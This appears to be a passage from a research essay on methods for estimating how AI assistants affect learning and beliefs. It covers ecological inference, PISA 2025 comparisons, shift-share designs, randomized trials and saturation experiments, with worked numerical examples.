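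Looking at each kind of task separately can help. In the ALEKS data, time spent on graph problems stayed about the same, so students don't seem to have used the time they saved on other problems to work on these. Supervised results on graph problems were also roughly flat, which is some evidence against a large general decline. But that evidence relies on a before-and-after comparison, and recovery from the pandemic could have hidden a loss.

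Students could also get worse at word problems with little change in their overall scores. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) reports no meaningful effect on average scores in American regions where students appeared to use ChatGPT more for school. If word problems made up a fifth of a supervised test, and the share students solved fell from 80% to 75%, that alone would lower the average score by only one percentage point.

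### When assistants can do the comparison tasks too

The graph problems in ALEKS worked as a comparison because they were inconvenient to do with AI. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that the boundary between tasks AI can and cannot do is "a moving target", and it has since moved a long way. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) judged in September that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could mostly operate ordinary software. An agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, can look at a graph and move the controls without the student touching anything.

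Students have already begun to use AI agents to complete their coursework. Sina's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), relaying a New York Times report, describes American students who hand entire online courses to agents. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) covers a new agent that completes college homework and submits it. Comparisons between kinds of written work are also becoming harder, because fewer written tasks remain that AI cannot do. An MIT committee concluded that AI can complete almost all written assignments for the university's undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*).

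As this happens, the estimated effect can shrink while the harm grows. Suppose students lose 1 point on a type of problem for every 10% of their practice on it that AI does for them.

| | Word practice done by AI | Graph practice done by AI | Loss on word problems | Loss on graph problems | Estimated effect | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 0% | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 50% | 0% | 5 | 0 | −5 | 2.5 |
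| 2027 | 60% | 50% | 6 | 5 | −1 | 5.5 |

A researcher who tracked only the estimated effect would report a recovery between 2025 and 2027, even though the average loss had more than doubled. A benefit that spread from one type of task to the other would seem to fade in the same way.

Agents also make records of study time unreliable. A student pasting in an answer after ten seconds is visible in the log, but an agent can work at a human pace. Blackboard, the maker of a widely used learning platform, says that neither it nor any other provider can reliably detect agents. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that colleges have found the same problem with Canvas, a rival platform. The ALEKS data end in 2025, so agents probably had little effect on them, but anyone who extends the series will have to account for agents.

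### What could replace fixed task types

Researchers could record when assistants became able to do each task, instead of labelling it only once. They would run each major model, including old ones that are still available, on every problem in a set and note the first model that could complete each problem when the student did no more than paste it in. Each problem would then have its own date of exposure, as offices do in a staggered rollout, and researchers could compare it with problems that assistants could not yet do. This comparison would be possible only until assistants could do every problem in the set. For school mathematics that may already have happened, so the method is mainly useful for studying the past few years.

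Comparing topics by where students practise them would remain useful as AI improves, because it relies on a teacher being in the room rather than on what AI cannot do. A school could have one class practise half the topics in the classroom without devices and the other half at home, have a second class do the reverse, and then test every topic under supervision. General changes in study habits would still cancel out. But classroom practice may teach more even without AI, so the school would need to know how large the gap was before late 2022, or find a home-practice group that worked without assistants.

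To detect those, researchers need supervised results that they can follow over time without subtracting anything. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a course that has held weekly AI-free coding quizzes since autumn 2023, in a browser that locks students out of other software. The quizzes measure what students can do alone. The course also holds oral exams in which students defend work they did with AI, which measure how well they understand and direct what AI produces. A course that repeated some of the same quiz questions each year could track unaided skill even as assistants learn to do more, although a record starting in autumn 2023 would miss almost the whole first year after ChatGPT's release.

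## Drawing conclusions from group averages

Even as assistants learn to do more tasks, people in some schools, regions and countries will use them more than people in others. A researcher can compare average results in high-use and low-use places using only published figures. But a pattern across places may not hold among the individuals in them. Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups.

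### Robinson's literacy figures

The classic warning about group averages is Robinson (1950), *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used literacy figures from the 1930 American census. Among people aged 10 or over, 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Across individuals, the correlation between being an immigrant and being illiterate was therefore positive but weak, at 0.118. But across the 48 states, those with a larger share of immigrants tended to have a smaller share of illiterate people, with a correlation of −0.526.

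Both correlations are correct. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the existing population could read. Someone who had only the state figures might commit the ecological fallacy by concluding that immigrants were more literate than other Americans, when they were less literate.

When Robinson combined the states into nine large divisions, the correlation strengthened to −0.619, although the underlying data were the same. Averaging evens out differences between individuals, so larger groups usually show stronger correlations. A correlation between AI use and test scores will therefore tend to look stronger across countries than across schools, even if the evidence is no better.

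*Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, gives a more recent example. Richer countries have somewhat higher suicide rates (a correlation of 0.28), yet among individuals, low social and economic status goes with a higher risk. Similarly, students who use assistants could outscore classmates who don't in every country, even if the countries with the most users had the lowest average scores.

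### When the group is the right target

Within a few years of Robinson's paper, the statistician Goodman worked out when researchers can safely infer individual behaviour from group data. Even so, the paper contributed to a virtual collapse in research on aggregate data, according to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*. Many researchers also drew the broader lesson that associations between individuals are always closer to the truth than associations between groups, a belief that *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes as common.

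The epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz argued in *The Fallacy of the Ecological Fallacy* (1994) that researchers wrongly treat every group correlation as a poor substitute for an individual one, and wrongly assume that features of a group can't cause disease. Data on individuals can give the wrong answer to a question about a group.

Robinson's own tables show that illiteracy among Black Americans varied widely with where they lived, although the national figures, 16% for Black Americans and 3% for white Americans, make race look like the characteristic that mattered. In the four divisions for which he printed full figures, all in the North or on the Pacific coast, only about 4% of Black people were illiterate. In the other five, which included the whole South, the figure was about 19%. White illiteracy was just under 3% in both sets of divisions. Places differed in how they treated Black people,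 above all in schooling, which was segregated and badly funded in the South, although some of the gap may reflect who moved north. A team at the Harvard School of Public Health that re-examined the study did not dispute Robinson's calculations but thought later researchers had read too much into them, according to Harvard Medical School.

AI assistants could have group effects too. If teachers set fewer essays as more of their students use AI, every student's writing might suffer equally, and only a comparison between schools could reveal the loss.

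### What the totals alone can establish

Sometimes a researcher knows how many people in a region use AI and how many do badly on a test, but not which people do both. In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out that totals like these still rule out some possibilities.

Take a region with 100 students, of whom 80 use AI and 30 are low performers. If all 20 non-users are low performers, the other 10 low performers must be users, which makes the rate among users 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%. If no non-users are low performers, all 30 are users, and the rate is 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. The true rate among users must lie between those limits. In general:

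lowest possible rate among users = (share of low performers − share of non-users) ÷ share of users, or 0 if that is negative

highest possible rate among users = share of low performers ÷ share of users, or 100% if that is larger

If 95 of the 100 students use AI, the limits on users' rate narrow to 26.3% and 31.6%, but only because users are now nearly the whole population, so their rate has to be close to the overall 30%. The rate among non-users could be anything from 0 to 100% in both cases. At 80% use, users' rate could be anywhere from 87.5 points lower than non-users' to 37.5 points higher. At 95% use, the range is still from 73.7 points lower to 31.6 points higher.

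PISA figures illustrate the bounds. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) puts the share of students who never or almost never use AI for schoolwork at almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Viet Nam. Cooperativa's *Uno de cada dos estudiantes chilenos usa IA en sus tareas* (2026) gives 6% for Chile, and Al Bayan's *5.3 % فقط من طلبة الإمارات لا يستخدمون الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) gives 5.3% for the United Arab Emirates. The OECD's *Executive Summary* of the PISA results gives the share of students who were low performers in all three of science, reading and mathematics. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

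| | Non-users | Low performers | Possible rate among users | Possible rate among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 40% | 8.8% | 0% to 14.7% | 0% to 22% |
| OECD average | 14% | 19.7% | 6.6% to 22.9% | 0% to 100% |
| Chile | 6% | 28.8% | 24.3% to 30.6% | 0% to 100% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% to 28.1% | 0% to 100% |
| Viet Nam | 4% | 26.0% | 22.9% to 27.1% | 0% to 100% |

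The totals limit the rate of low performance among non-users only in Japan, because Japan has many non-users and few low performers. The OECD does not need these bounds, because it asks the students who take its PISA tests about their AI use. The bounds are more useful when one organisation holds the exam results and another holds the figures on AI use.

Data on smaller groups can narrow the bounds. Suppose the region with 80% use consists of two equally large schools. In one, everyone uses AI and 40% are low performers. In the other, 60% use AI and 20% are low performers. The rate among users in the first school must be 40%, and combining the schools puts the rate among users in the whole region between 25% and 37.5%. For non-users, the upper limit falls from 100% to 50%. Either group could still have done worse than the other.

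### Goodman's regression and King's model

Narrower answers require assumptions. Leo Goodman's method, also from 1953, assumes that users have the same rate of low performance everywhere and so do non-users, apart from variation unrelated to how many people use AI. The points for different regions should then lie around a straight line:

share of low performers = rate among non-users + (rate among users − rate among non-users) × share who use AI

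If 26% of students are low performers in places where 40% use AI, and 22% are low performers in places where 80% use it, a straight line through these two points falls by 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in use. Extending the line to zero use gives a low-performer rate of 30% among non-users, and extending it to universal use gives 20% among users.

The method can fail badly when places differ in ways other than AI use. A line through the figures for Japan and Viet Nam implies that 28% of AI users and −20% of non-users are low performers. A negative rate is impossible, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. If the two countries had differed a little less, both rates might have looked plausible but been just as meaningless.

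Spillovers also violate Goodman's assumption, but the slope can still be useful. Suppose using AI lowers a person's own score by 4 points, and other people's use lowers everyone's score by up to 3 more, in proportion to how many people use it. Average scores would fall by 1.4 points in a region with 20% use and by 5.6 points in one with 80% use, so the line through these points has a slope of −7. If nothing else differs between the regions, this slope correctly measures the overall effect, which is a 7-point drop in a region's average score when it moves from no use to universal use. A person who starts using AI while everyone else's use stays the same would lose only 4 points.

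The political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's approach with the bounds in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997). In the region with 80% use and 30% low performers, many pairs of rates fit the totals. The share of low performers might be 20% among users and 70% among non-users, or 25% among users and 50% among non-users. King's model assumes that the true pairs in different regions cluster around a common centre. If the other regions suggest a centre near 25% and 50%, the model estimates that pair for this region too. Its estimates can never fall below zero or exceed 100%.

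The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues objected to King's method in a 1998 review. They tested it on data where they already knew the right answers. Some estimates missed by much more than their stated margins of error, and King's diagnostic checks did not reliably identify which ones. They also compared the method with a deliberately simple model, which assumes that both groups in a region have the same rate. In the example, users and non-users would both be at 30%. This model also fits the totals perfectly, so the totals alone can't show which model is right.

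King replied in 1999 that the reviewers had misunderstood both his method and their own results, and complained that they would not share their data and software. His book also extends the model to cases where the rates change with the makeup of a region, but the researcher has to decide how to model that change, and the totals provide little help.

Freedman's alternative assumes that different groups in the same area behave alike. This sounds naive for voting, the main intended use of King's method, because different groups in a district often vote differently. It is more plausible for AI assistants. If assistants affected people mainly through shared schools, workplaces and media, users and non-users in the same region would be alike, and most differences would be between regions. When 95% of people use AI, the totals contain almost no information about the other 5%, so King's estimate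 for them depends on the assumed cluster.

Errors in measuring use add another bias. In studies of individuals, random mistakes about who is exposed usually make an effect look smaller. Brenner, Savitz and colleagues (1992), in *Effects of Nondifferential Exposure Misclassification in Ecologic Studies*, showed that in comparisons of groups, such mistakes make the effect look larger, sometimes much larger. For example, if true use is 40% in one region and 80% in another, and a quarter of users deny it, a survey will find 30% and 60%. The measured difference in use is then 30 percentage points instead of 40. If average scores differ by 4 points between the regions, the estimated effect of going from no use to universal use rises from 10 points to about 13. Unreported use would exaggerate a benefit in the same way.

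### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

PISA provides data on both individuals and countries, so researchers can compare the patterns at each level. In 2025, it asked students how often they used chatbots for four purposes: to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft written assignments, and "to help me learn". On average across OECD countries, 86% of students had used chatbots for at least one of these purposes, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

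In most countries, students who didn't use AI for a specific task, such as drafting, scored higher in science than those who did. The Star reports that, after adjusting for family background, students who never or almost never drafted text with AI averaged 509 points, while those who did so almost every day averaged 481. The 28-point gap is equivalent to more than a year of typical learning.

The pattern was different for general learning. Weekly users scored about the same as students who never used AI for this purpose, once the OECD adjusted for family background, while students who used it either more or less often than weekly scored lower than non-users. The Star writes that weekly users outperformed everyone, including non-users, but the OECD describes those two groups as similar, so any lead was presumably small.

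The 28-point gap may reflect what students use AI for more than whether they use it, though it is easy to mistake for a comparison between users and non-users. Only 14% of students avoid AI for all four purposes, so many of those who never draft essays with it must use it for something else. Such a student may, for example, ask a chatbot for explanations every evening.

Selection could also explain much of the non-users' lead. Schleicher notes that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. Family background doesn't explain the lead, because students who avoided AI for schoolwork tended to come from poorer families, and poorer students usually score lower. But adjusting for family background doesn't account for how well students were doing before they started using AI, which PISA doesn't measure because it tests each student only once.

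The pattern also varies between countries. Students who regularly drafted text with AI scored 29 points lower than others in Canada and 36 points lower in New Zealand. In Thailand and Macao, they scored 24 and 21 points higher. It seems more likely that different kinds of students draft with AI in each country than that its effect differs this much between school systems. If mainly ambitious students drafted with AI in a country, they would score higher than others even if it taught them nothing.

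Differences in student and school background may explain an apparent benefit of teaching students to assess AI-generated information. Among daily AI users, those whose lessons regularly asked them to do this scored 13 points higher, according to The Star, but better-off students get such lessons more often. When the OECD accounted for the background of students and their schools, it found no association on average between having done this kind of exercise and science scores.

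The OECD warns that its results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use" and may reflect who adopts AI and how they use it. The Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) quotes this warning, but only after stating that PISA found AI had led to a drop in test scores. The data can't support that claim, nor do they show that AI is harmless, because differences in who adopts AI could also be hiding part of a harm.

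### Why countries with more AI use score lower

Across countries, too, more AI use goes with lower scores. Schleicher plots each country's average science score against an index of how often its students use AI for schoolwork. Differences in use account for 16% of the variation in average scores, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.4.

It would be tempting to treat this as confirmation of the gap between individual students, but the two patterns could have quite different causes. The gap within a country combines the direct effect with selection, whereas between countries:

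gap between countries with universal use and no use = direct effect + spillover effect + everything else that differs between the countries

The most obvious other difference between countries is national wealth, which accounts for about half of the variation in their PISA performance. The OECD also suggests that weaker school systems may have adopted AI faster to make up for their problems, in which case low scores would be causing AI use. The pattern also has clear exceptions, such as Singapore, where the government has promoted AI in schools. Its students score higher than those in Japan and Estonia, who use AI relatively little and also score well.

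A correlation between countries can be much stronger than the correlation within them. Across all the countries and economies in PISA, the number of school computers per student has a correlation of 0.60 with science scores, or 0.37 after adjusting for national income. Within countries, students at schools with more computers score no higher on average. A ministry that compared only countries might expect a large benefit from buying computers, even though comparing its own schools would give it no reason to.

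Robinson also derived an equation that links the two levels. Rearranged, it is:

correlation across all students = √(a × b) × correlation between countries + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × average correlation within countries

Here a is the share of the variation in AI use that lies between countries rather than within them, and b is the same share for scores. Suppose a is 10% and b is 30%. The correlation between countries then has a weight of 0.17, and the correlation within them has a weight of 0.79. If students who used AI more did slightly better within countries, with an average correlation of +0.1, the correlation across all students would be 0.17 × (−0.4) + 0.79 × 0.1 = +0.01, even though Schleicher's chart would show the same downward line.

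Comparing changes in scores is more informative than comparing levels, because it removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as wealth. Almost no students were using chatbots when they took PISA in 2022, so the level of use in 2025 roughly equals the increase since then. If more use lowered scores, scores should have fallen most in high-use countries. The figures for three of the countries above show the opposite pattern.

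| | Non-users in 2025 | Science score in 2025 | Change in science since 2022 | Change in reading | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Almost 40% | 538 | −9 | −13 | −10 |
| Chile | 6% | 442 | −1 | −12 | −9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.3% | 458 | +26 | +15 | +21 |

Japan's low use of AI looks like an advantage when countries are compared by their scores, but the United Arab Emirates, where use is almost universal, did far better when they are compared by how much their scores changed. Three countries are too few to show that AI helped, and the Emirates' gain has other possible explanations. Immigrant students there score 94 points higher in science than other students, so if their share of the sample grew by 10 percentage points, the average would rise by about 9 points even if no one learned more. A researcher could use the OECD's tables to repeat the comparison for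 every country that took part in both rounds and adjust for such shifts in the sample.

The OECD has made this kind of comparison for phone bans. In 2025, countries where more schools banned phones tended to have lower science scores. But countries where bans had spread most since 2022 had done no better or worse than others over that time. The OECD says school systems that already had poor results may have been more likely to introduce bans.

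### Predicting exposure from the mix of jobs

Even a comparison of changes can mislead if people in some regions take up AI because things there are already getting better or worse. Economists try to avoid this with a shift-share design. They predict how much AI use will rise in each region from the jobs people did there before assistants existed:

predicted rise in use = sum over all occupations of (the occupation's share of the region's workers before late 2022 × the national rise in use in that occupation)

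The table works through an invented example.

| | National rise in use | Share of workers in a city region | Share of workers in a rural region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and software jobs | 60 points | 50% | 20% |
| Teaching and health | 30 points | 30% | 20% |
| Manual jobs | 10 points | 20% | 60% |
| Predicted rise in use | | 41 points | 24 points |

If use rises as predicted and average scores on a reasoning test fall by 0.85 points more in the city region, the estimated effect of going from no use to universal use is −0.85 ÷ 0.17 = −5 points. This estimate includes spillovers within a region but misses any that affect all regions equally. The prediction uses only earlier jobs and national trends, so people who take up chatbots because their skills are slipping can't distort it. Blank and colleagues similarly used households' browsing from 2021 to predict who would adopt ChatGPT.

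Researchers could do the same with schools by using subjects instead of jobs. They would predict higher exposure for a school where most coursework in 2021 was essays than for one that relied more on laboratory work and musical performance.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), a well-known study of this type, used each area's mix of industries to predict where industrial robots would spread in the United States. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Before 1990, when there were few robots, the areas that later became heavily exposed had followed similar trends to other areas, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for other reasons.

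The design fails when the job mix also predicts other changes that affect scores. Regions with many office workers, for example, have seen more remote work since 2020 and were more exposed to layoffs at technology companies. If remote work alone lowered scores by half a point more in the city region than in the rural one, only 0.35 points of the difference between them would be due to AI. The true effect would be about −2 points, but the estimate would be −5.

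Economists have two ways to defend a shift-share estimate. One, from Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift (2020), treats the regions' job mix as the source of the comparison, so the job mix must be unrelated to other trends in the outcome. Their method shows which occupations contribute most to the estimate. If it depends mainly on software workers, the researcher should look for anything else that happened in places with many of them.

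Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel (2022) show that an estimate can be sound even when the job mix is related to other trends, as long as the national changes in different occupations are as good as random and there are many of them. It is hard to argue that AI assistants meet these conditions, because use has probably risen most in desk jobs that require a degree, and those jobs have a lot else in common. A study could include hundreds of occupations and still mostly compare office work with manual work.

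The results are also less precise than they appear, because regions with similar jobs tend to have similar errors, even if they are far apart, and ordinary calculations treat those errors as independent. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales (2019) tested this by inventing random changes for each industry, which could not have affected anyone. Standard tests should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time, but did so in up to 55% of cases.

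Checking earlier trends, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did, helps less here. Even if regions with high and low predicted AI use had similar trends from 2015 to 2019, remote work could still explain a later difference, because it became common only in 2020. To separate its effect from that of AI, a researcher would need regions with similar amounts of remote work but very different predicted AI use. There may not be many, because remote work and predicted AI use both depend on how many people work at desks.

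## Experiments that give or withhold access at random

Deciding at random who gets an assistant avoids a problem with comparing regions, which is that people in high-use places may always differ in some other way, such as how many of them work from home. With random assignment, the groups with and without an assistant will be alike on average beforehand, so any later difference beyond chance comes from access. Random assignment does not remove spillovers, in which some people's use of assistants affects others.

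### Trials on learning

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI, and those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

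In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest that students may have lost interest in the hint version once they realised it would not give them the answers. In their own trial of more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, which gave them a reason to keep going. Among these students, those with an AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later on the first type of problem they had practised, but the gain was only marginally significant.

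Harm can appear after a single short session. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group solved practice problems with the help of a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

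| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after using AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Difference in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |

The largest estimate, −0.45, is probably too large. In that experiment, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass by copying answers. They excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. When they screened people with a test beforehand, the effect fell by more than half.

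Participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers and they could skip any problem. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% for the others. Part of the loss may therefore be a loss of patience, which would also matter if it lasted. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so they can't tell whether the loss lasted.

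Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that AI access helped undergraduates learn. The October 2026 version of their paper reports a gain of 0.28 SD on the immediate test and 0.21 SD a week later, although the later gain is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Some students broke the rules during the immediate test, more often in the AI group, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. The later estimate is less precise, but nobody broke the rules on that test.

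They also pooled 14 other trials that tested students without AI after they had learned with it. The average gain was 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). That average combines ordinary chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so it isn't the effect of any one product. Restricting the AI doesn't always help. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor and found a gain of 0.23 SD. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 SD better than those who had to read on their own first.

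How people use the assistant probably explains some of the disagreement. In the larger fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems unaided. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% among people who never had AI. But only access was assigned at random. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who had it but ignored it solved 89%, so the people who asked for answers may have differed from the others to begin with.

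Work done with an assistant shows clearer gains. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at OpenAI and Bocconi University, gave 1,053 first-year students 45 minutes to advise a university shop on selling more to alumni. Experts rated the advice 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5 when students worked without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised the rating by 0.86 points and left the diversity of ideas largely unchanged. The trial did not test what students could do afterwards without ChatGPT. It also assigned whole classes to conditions, and with 13 classes and four conditions, each condition had only about three classes, so one unusually good class could noticeably affect the result.

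### Trials on belief

The largest trials on belief tested whether a chatbot could change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 2025). The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

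Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, studied real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were about 10 points.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

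In all three studies, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. The results show how an assistant could change people's beliefs if its maker or a political campaign wanted it to, but not how beliefs change when people ask an ordinary assistant about the news.

### Why the results don't scale up

Multiplying a trial's result by the share of people who use assistants is an unreliable way to forecast the effect on a population. In OECD countries, 46% of 15-year-olds use chatbots at least weekly to learn. With that share, the forecast is a rise of about 13 points in average PISA scores based on the 0.28 SD gain among American undergraduates, but a fall of about 9 based on the 0.20 SD loss from the larger fractions experiment. Both trials may be right about what they measured, but neither measured the effect of years of weekly use on teenagers.

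Most trials are far too short for that. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed more than 800 papers relevant to AI in schools and judged that only 20 had strong causal evidence. Much of the research took place in constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute session. Effects could build over months, as they seem to have among students in the Chinese county, or fade as people learn when to rely on an assistant.

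Trials also control how people spend their time. In the undergraduate experiment, most students used all 35 minutes allowed, with or without AI. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. At home, the same student might have AI write the essay in ten minutes and then stop. People in a persuasion trial have likewise agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, whereas a voter at home can close the chat.

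Another problem is that the group without AI has usually used it before, so a trial today can't measure the effect of habits that both groups already have. More than 80% of students at the college in the undergraduate experiment already used AI. If two years of use had made them all worse at studying alone, both groups would have started with the same loss, and comparing them would have shown only the effect of one more session.

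Finally, a small trial leaves everything around the participants unchanged. Giving a hundred students a chatbot for an afternoon won't make their university replace essays with exams or change what employers expect of graduates. In an election, opposing campaigns can both use chatbots. If each moves voters 4 points toward its side, the effects might cancel out in the vote count while voters still see twice as many false claims.

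### Giving access to whole classes

Trials in real courses avoid some of these problems. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI tutor to their course pages for a semester. Among the 2,379 students, those in classes with the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than those in sections of the same course without it, and 0.29 SD lower across all courses. Because whole classes had access, the difference includes spillovers between classmates.

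But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of students who could use the tutor ever did. If using it caused the whole 0.29 SD loss, each user would have lost 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a typical student to about the bottom 3% of the class. Most of the loss must have another explanation. Seeing the tutor on the course page may have convinced students that AI was acceptable, so they used ChatGPT more. Or the instructors with the tutor may have graded more harshly, since chance can easily produce such differences among 30 people. The estimate for all courses was significant only at the 10% level.

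The trial still set a useful example because the university's provost asked for it before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Longer trials are also feasible. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students rather than giving answers.

### Varying how many people have access

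Giving access to everyone in a class mixes the direct effect with spillovers. A two-stage saturation trial can separate them. Researchers first use a lottery to set the share of people in each school or town who get access. They then hold a second lottery within each place to choose those people.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a study of job counselling for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly set the share of eligible people offered counselling at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% in each of 235 local areas. After eight months, people offered counselling were more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But part of that gain came at the expense of jobseekers without an offer, who did worse than similar people in areas with no programme. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.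 A trial that only compared individuals within one area would have counted the losses of those without an offer as part of the programme's benefit.

The table applies the design to AI assistants, using invented scores from a supervised test taken without AI. Half the schools give access to 20% of their students, and the other half give it to 80%.

| | Students with access | Students without access | School average |
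|---|---|---|---|
| Schools with 20% access | 71 | 69 | 69.4 |
| Schools with 80% access | 69 | 65 | 68.2 |

The four scores for students with and without access yield five estimates.

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect where few have access | 71 − 69 | +2 |
| Direct effect where most have access | 69 − 65 | +4 |
| Spillover effect on students without access | 65 − 69 | −4 |
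| Spillover effect on students with access | 69 − 71 | −2 |
| Change in the average | 68.2 − 69.4 | −1.2 |

An ordinary trial inside any of these schools would show that access helps, and the benefit would look twice as large in schools where most students had access. Yet average scores are lower in those schools. The benefit looks larger only because students without access have fallen further behind. For example, teachers might have started setting work as if everyone had an assistant.

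To compare these results with a world without access, the trial would also need schools where nobody has it. Even then, it would miss the effects of anything all the schools share, such as AI-written text on the web. Assigning whole towns captures more spillovers than assigning schools, but leaves fewer places to compare.

Saturation trials have to be large. A trial that randomizes individual students needs about 3,100 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. A trial that compares the average scores of schools with high and low access would need about 500 schools for the same chance, if it tests 100 students in each and 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that to about 100 schools if those scores predicted 80% of the variation. A national education ministry could manage a trial of that size.

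As with the office licences, free alternatives are a harder problem than size. If 90% of students already use an assistant and the trial gives licences to 20% of students in some schools and 80% in others, use would be 92% in the first group and 98% in the second, a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 60. A spillover of 4 points would shrink to about 0.4. The design would work better among people who still rarely use assistants, such as Europeans over 65. In schools, researchers could vary something students can't get for free, such as a place in a supervised homework room without devices.

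Spillovers also make consent difficult. If the invented scores were real, students without access in the 80% schools would have lost 4 points because of a trial that gave them nothing. A head teacher can agree on behalf of a school, but those students may not have agreed themselves. Researchers should at least inform everyone affected, set a level of harm at which the trial stops, and offer extra teaching to anyone the trial harms.

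### Taking access away

When nearly everyone already uses a product, researchers can pay some people to stop, which can reveal both its harms and its benefits. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen American users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users' wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news.

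The lottery included only people who would accept less than about $100 to leave Facebook, so it provides little evidence about those most attached to the platform. The friends of those who left stayed on Facebook and kept socializing there, so the experiment also can't show what would happen if everyone left.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. Being the only one to leave was $87 worse for them than everyone leaving together. Someone who saw only the $59 figure would conclude that TikTok made these students better off.

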